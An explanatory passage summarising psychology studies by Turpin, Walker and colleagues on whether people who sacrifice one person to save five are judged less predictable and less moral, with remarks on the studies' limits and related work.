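The critic called Yudkowsky dangerous partly because he couldn't predict Yudkowsky's moral judgements. Psychologists have tested whether people in general react this way to someone who sacrifices one person to save several. *The search for predictable moral partners* (Turpin, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports six studies with 1,988 US residents and 81 Dani people, members of a traditional society in Papua.

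In the first study in *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021), participants read about a runaway trolley and a bomb. In each story, somebody could save five people by pushing one person onto the tracks or onto the bomb. Participants learned whether he had done it or had let the five come to harm, and then rated how moral and how predictable he was. The third study added milder versions, in which the rescuer pulled a switch or threw the bomb outside a restaurant. In the fifth, participants also said what they would have done themselves. The Dani weren't familiar with trolleys, so their version had a falling tree. They answered through a local interpreter who didn't know the hypothesis.

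Participants judged the person who sacrificed one to save five as less predictable and less moral than the person who did nothing. Turpin and colleagues found the same pattern among the Dani. The pattern also remained after they accounted for how typical each choice seemed and for participants' preference for people who would choose as they would. When the researchers made the sacrificing person's actions seem more predictable, participants no longer preferred the person who did nothing. This last result matters most because, without it, the ratings might only mean that people call anyone they dislike unpredictable.

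Turpin told Kara-Yakoubian that people may suspect somebody who makes calculated sacrifices would abandon a deal or betray them if offered enough. The manager has a similar worry about her donor, who will keep his promise until his estimate changes enough.

However, the studies measured only how predictable people seemed. Nobody had to forecast what either person would do next, so the studies can't show whether the ratings were accurate. A person who always saves the larger number is easy to predict when everyone can count the people on the tracks, but hard to predict when the numbers are his own guesses about later generations. The stories included no cases of the second kind. *Deontologists, Utilitarians, and Predictability*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, mentions a paper by Capraro and colleagues. According to the paper's title, people who refuse to sacrifice someone in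 a similar dilemma seem more generous in economic games than they really are.

*Better the two devils you know, than the one you don't* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) reports a second set of six studies, with 2,646 participants, about people who had plainly done wrong. Participants thought better of somebody who committed an assault and a theft for an obvious bad reason than of somebody who committed only the assault, for no reason they could understand. The result supports the first paper, but four researchers worked on both, so it isn't an independent check.

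How much people value reliability may also depend on what they want from the other person. Moore, Lewis and colleagues studied how people's preferences between benevolence and integrity change between relationships in *Benevolent friends and high integrity leaders* (2023). Turpin's own work dealt only with decisions to kill, so he didn't know whether people would think any less of a friend who gave presents at unpredictable times.
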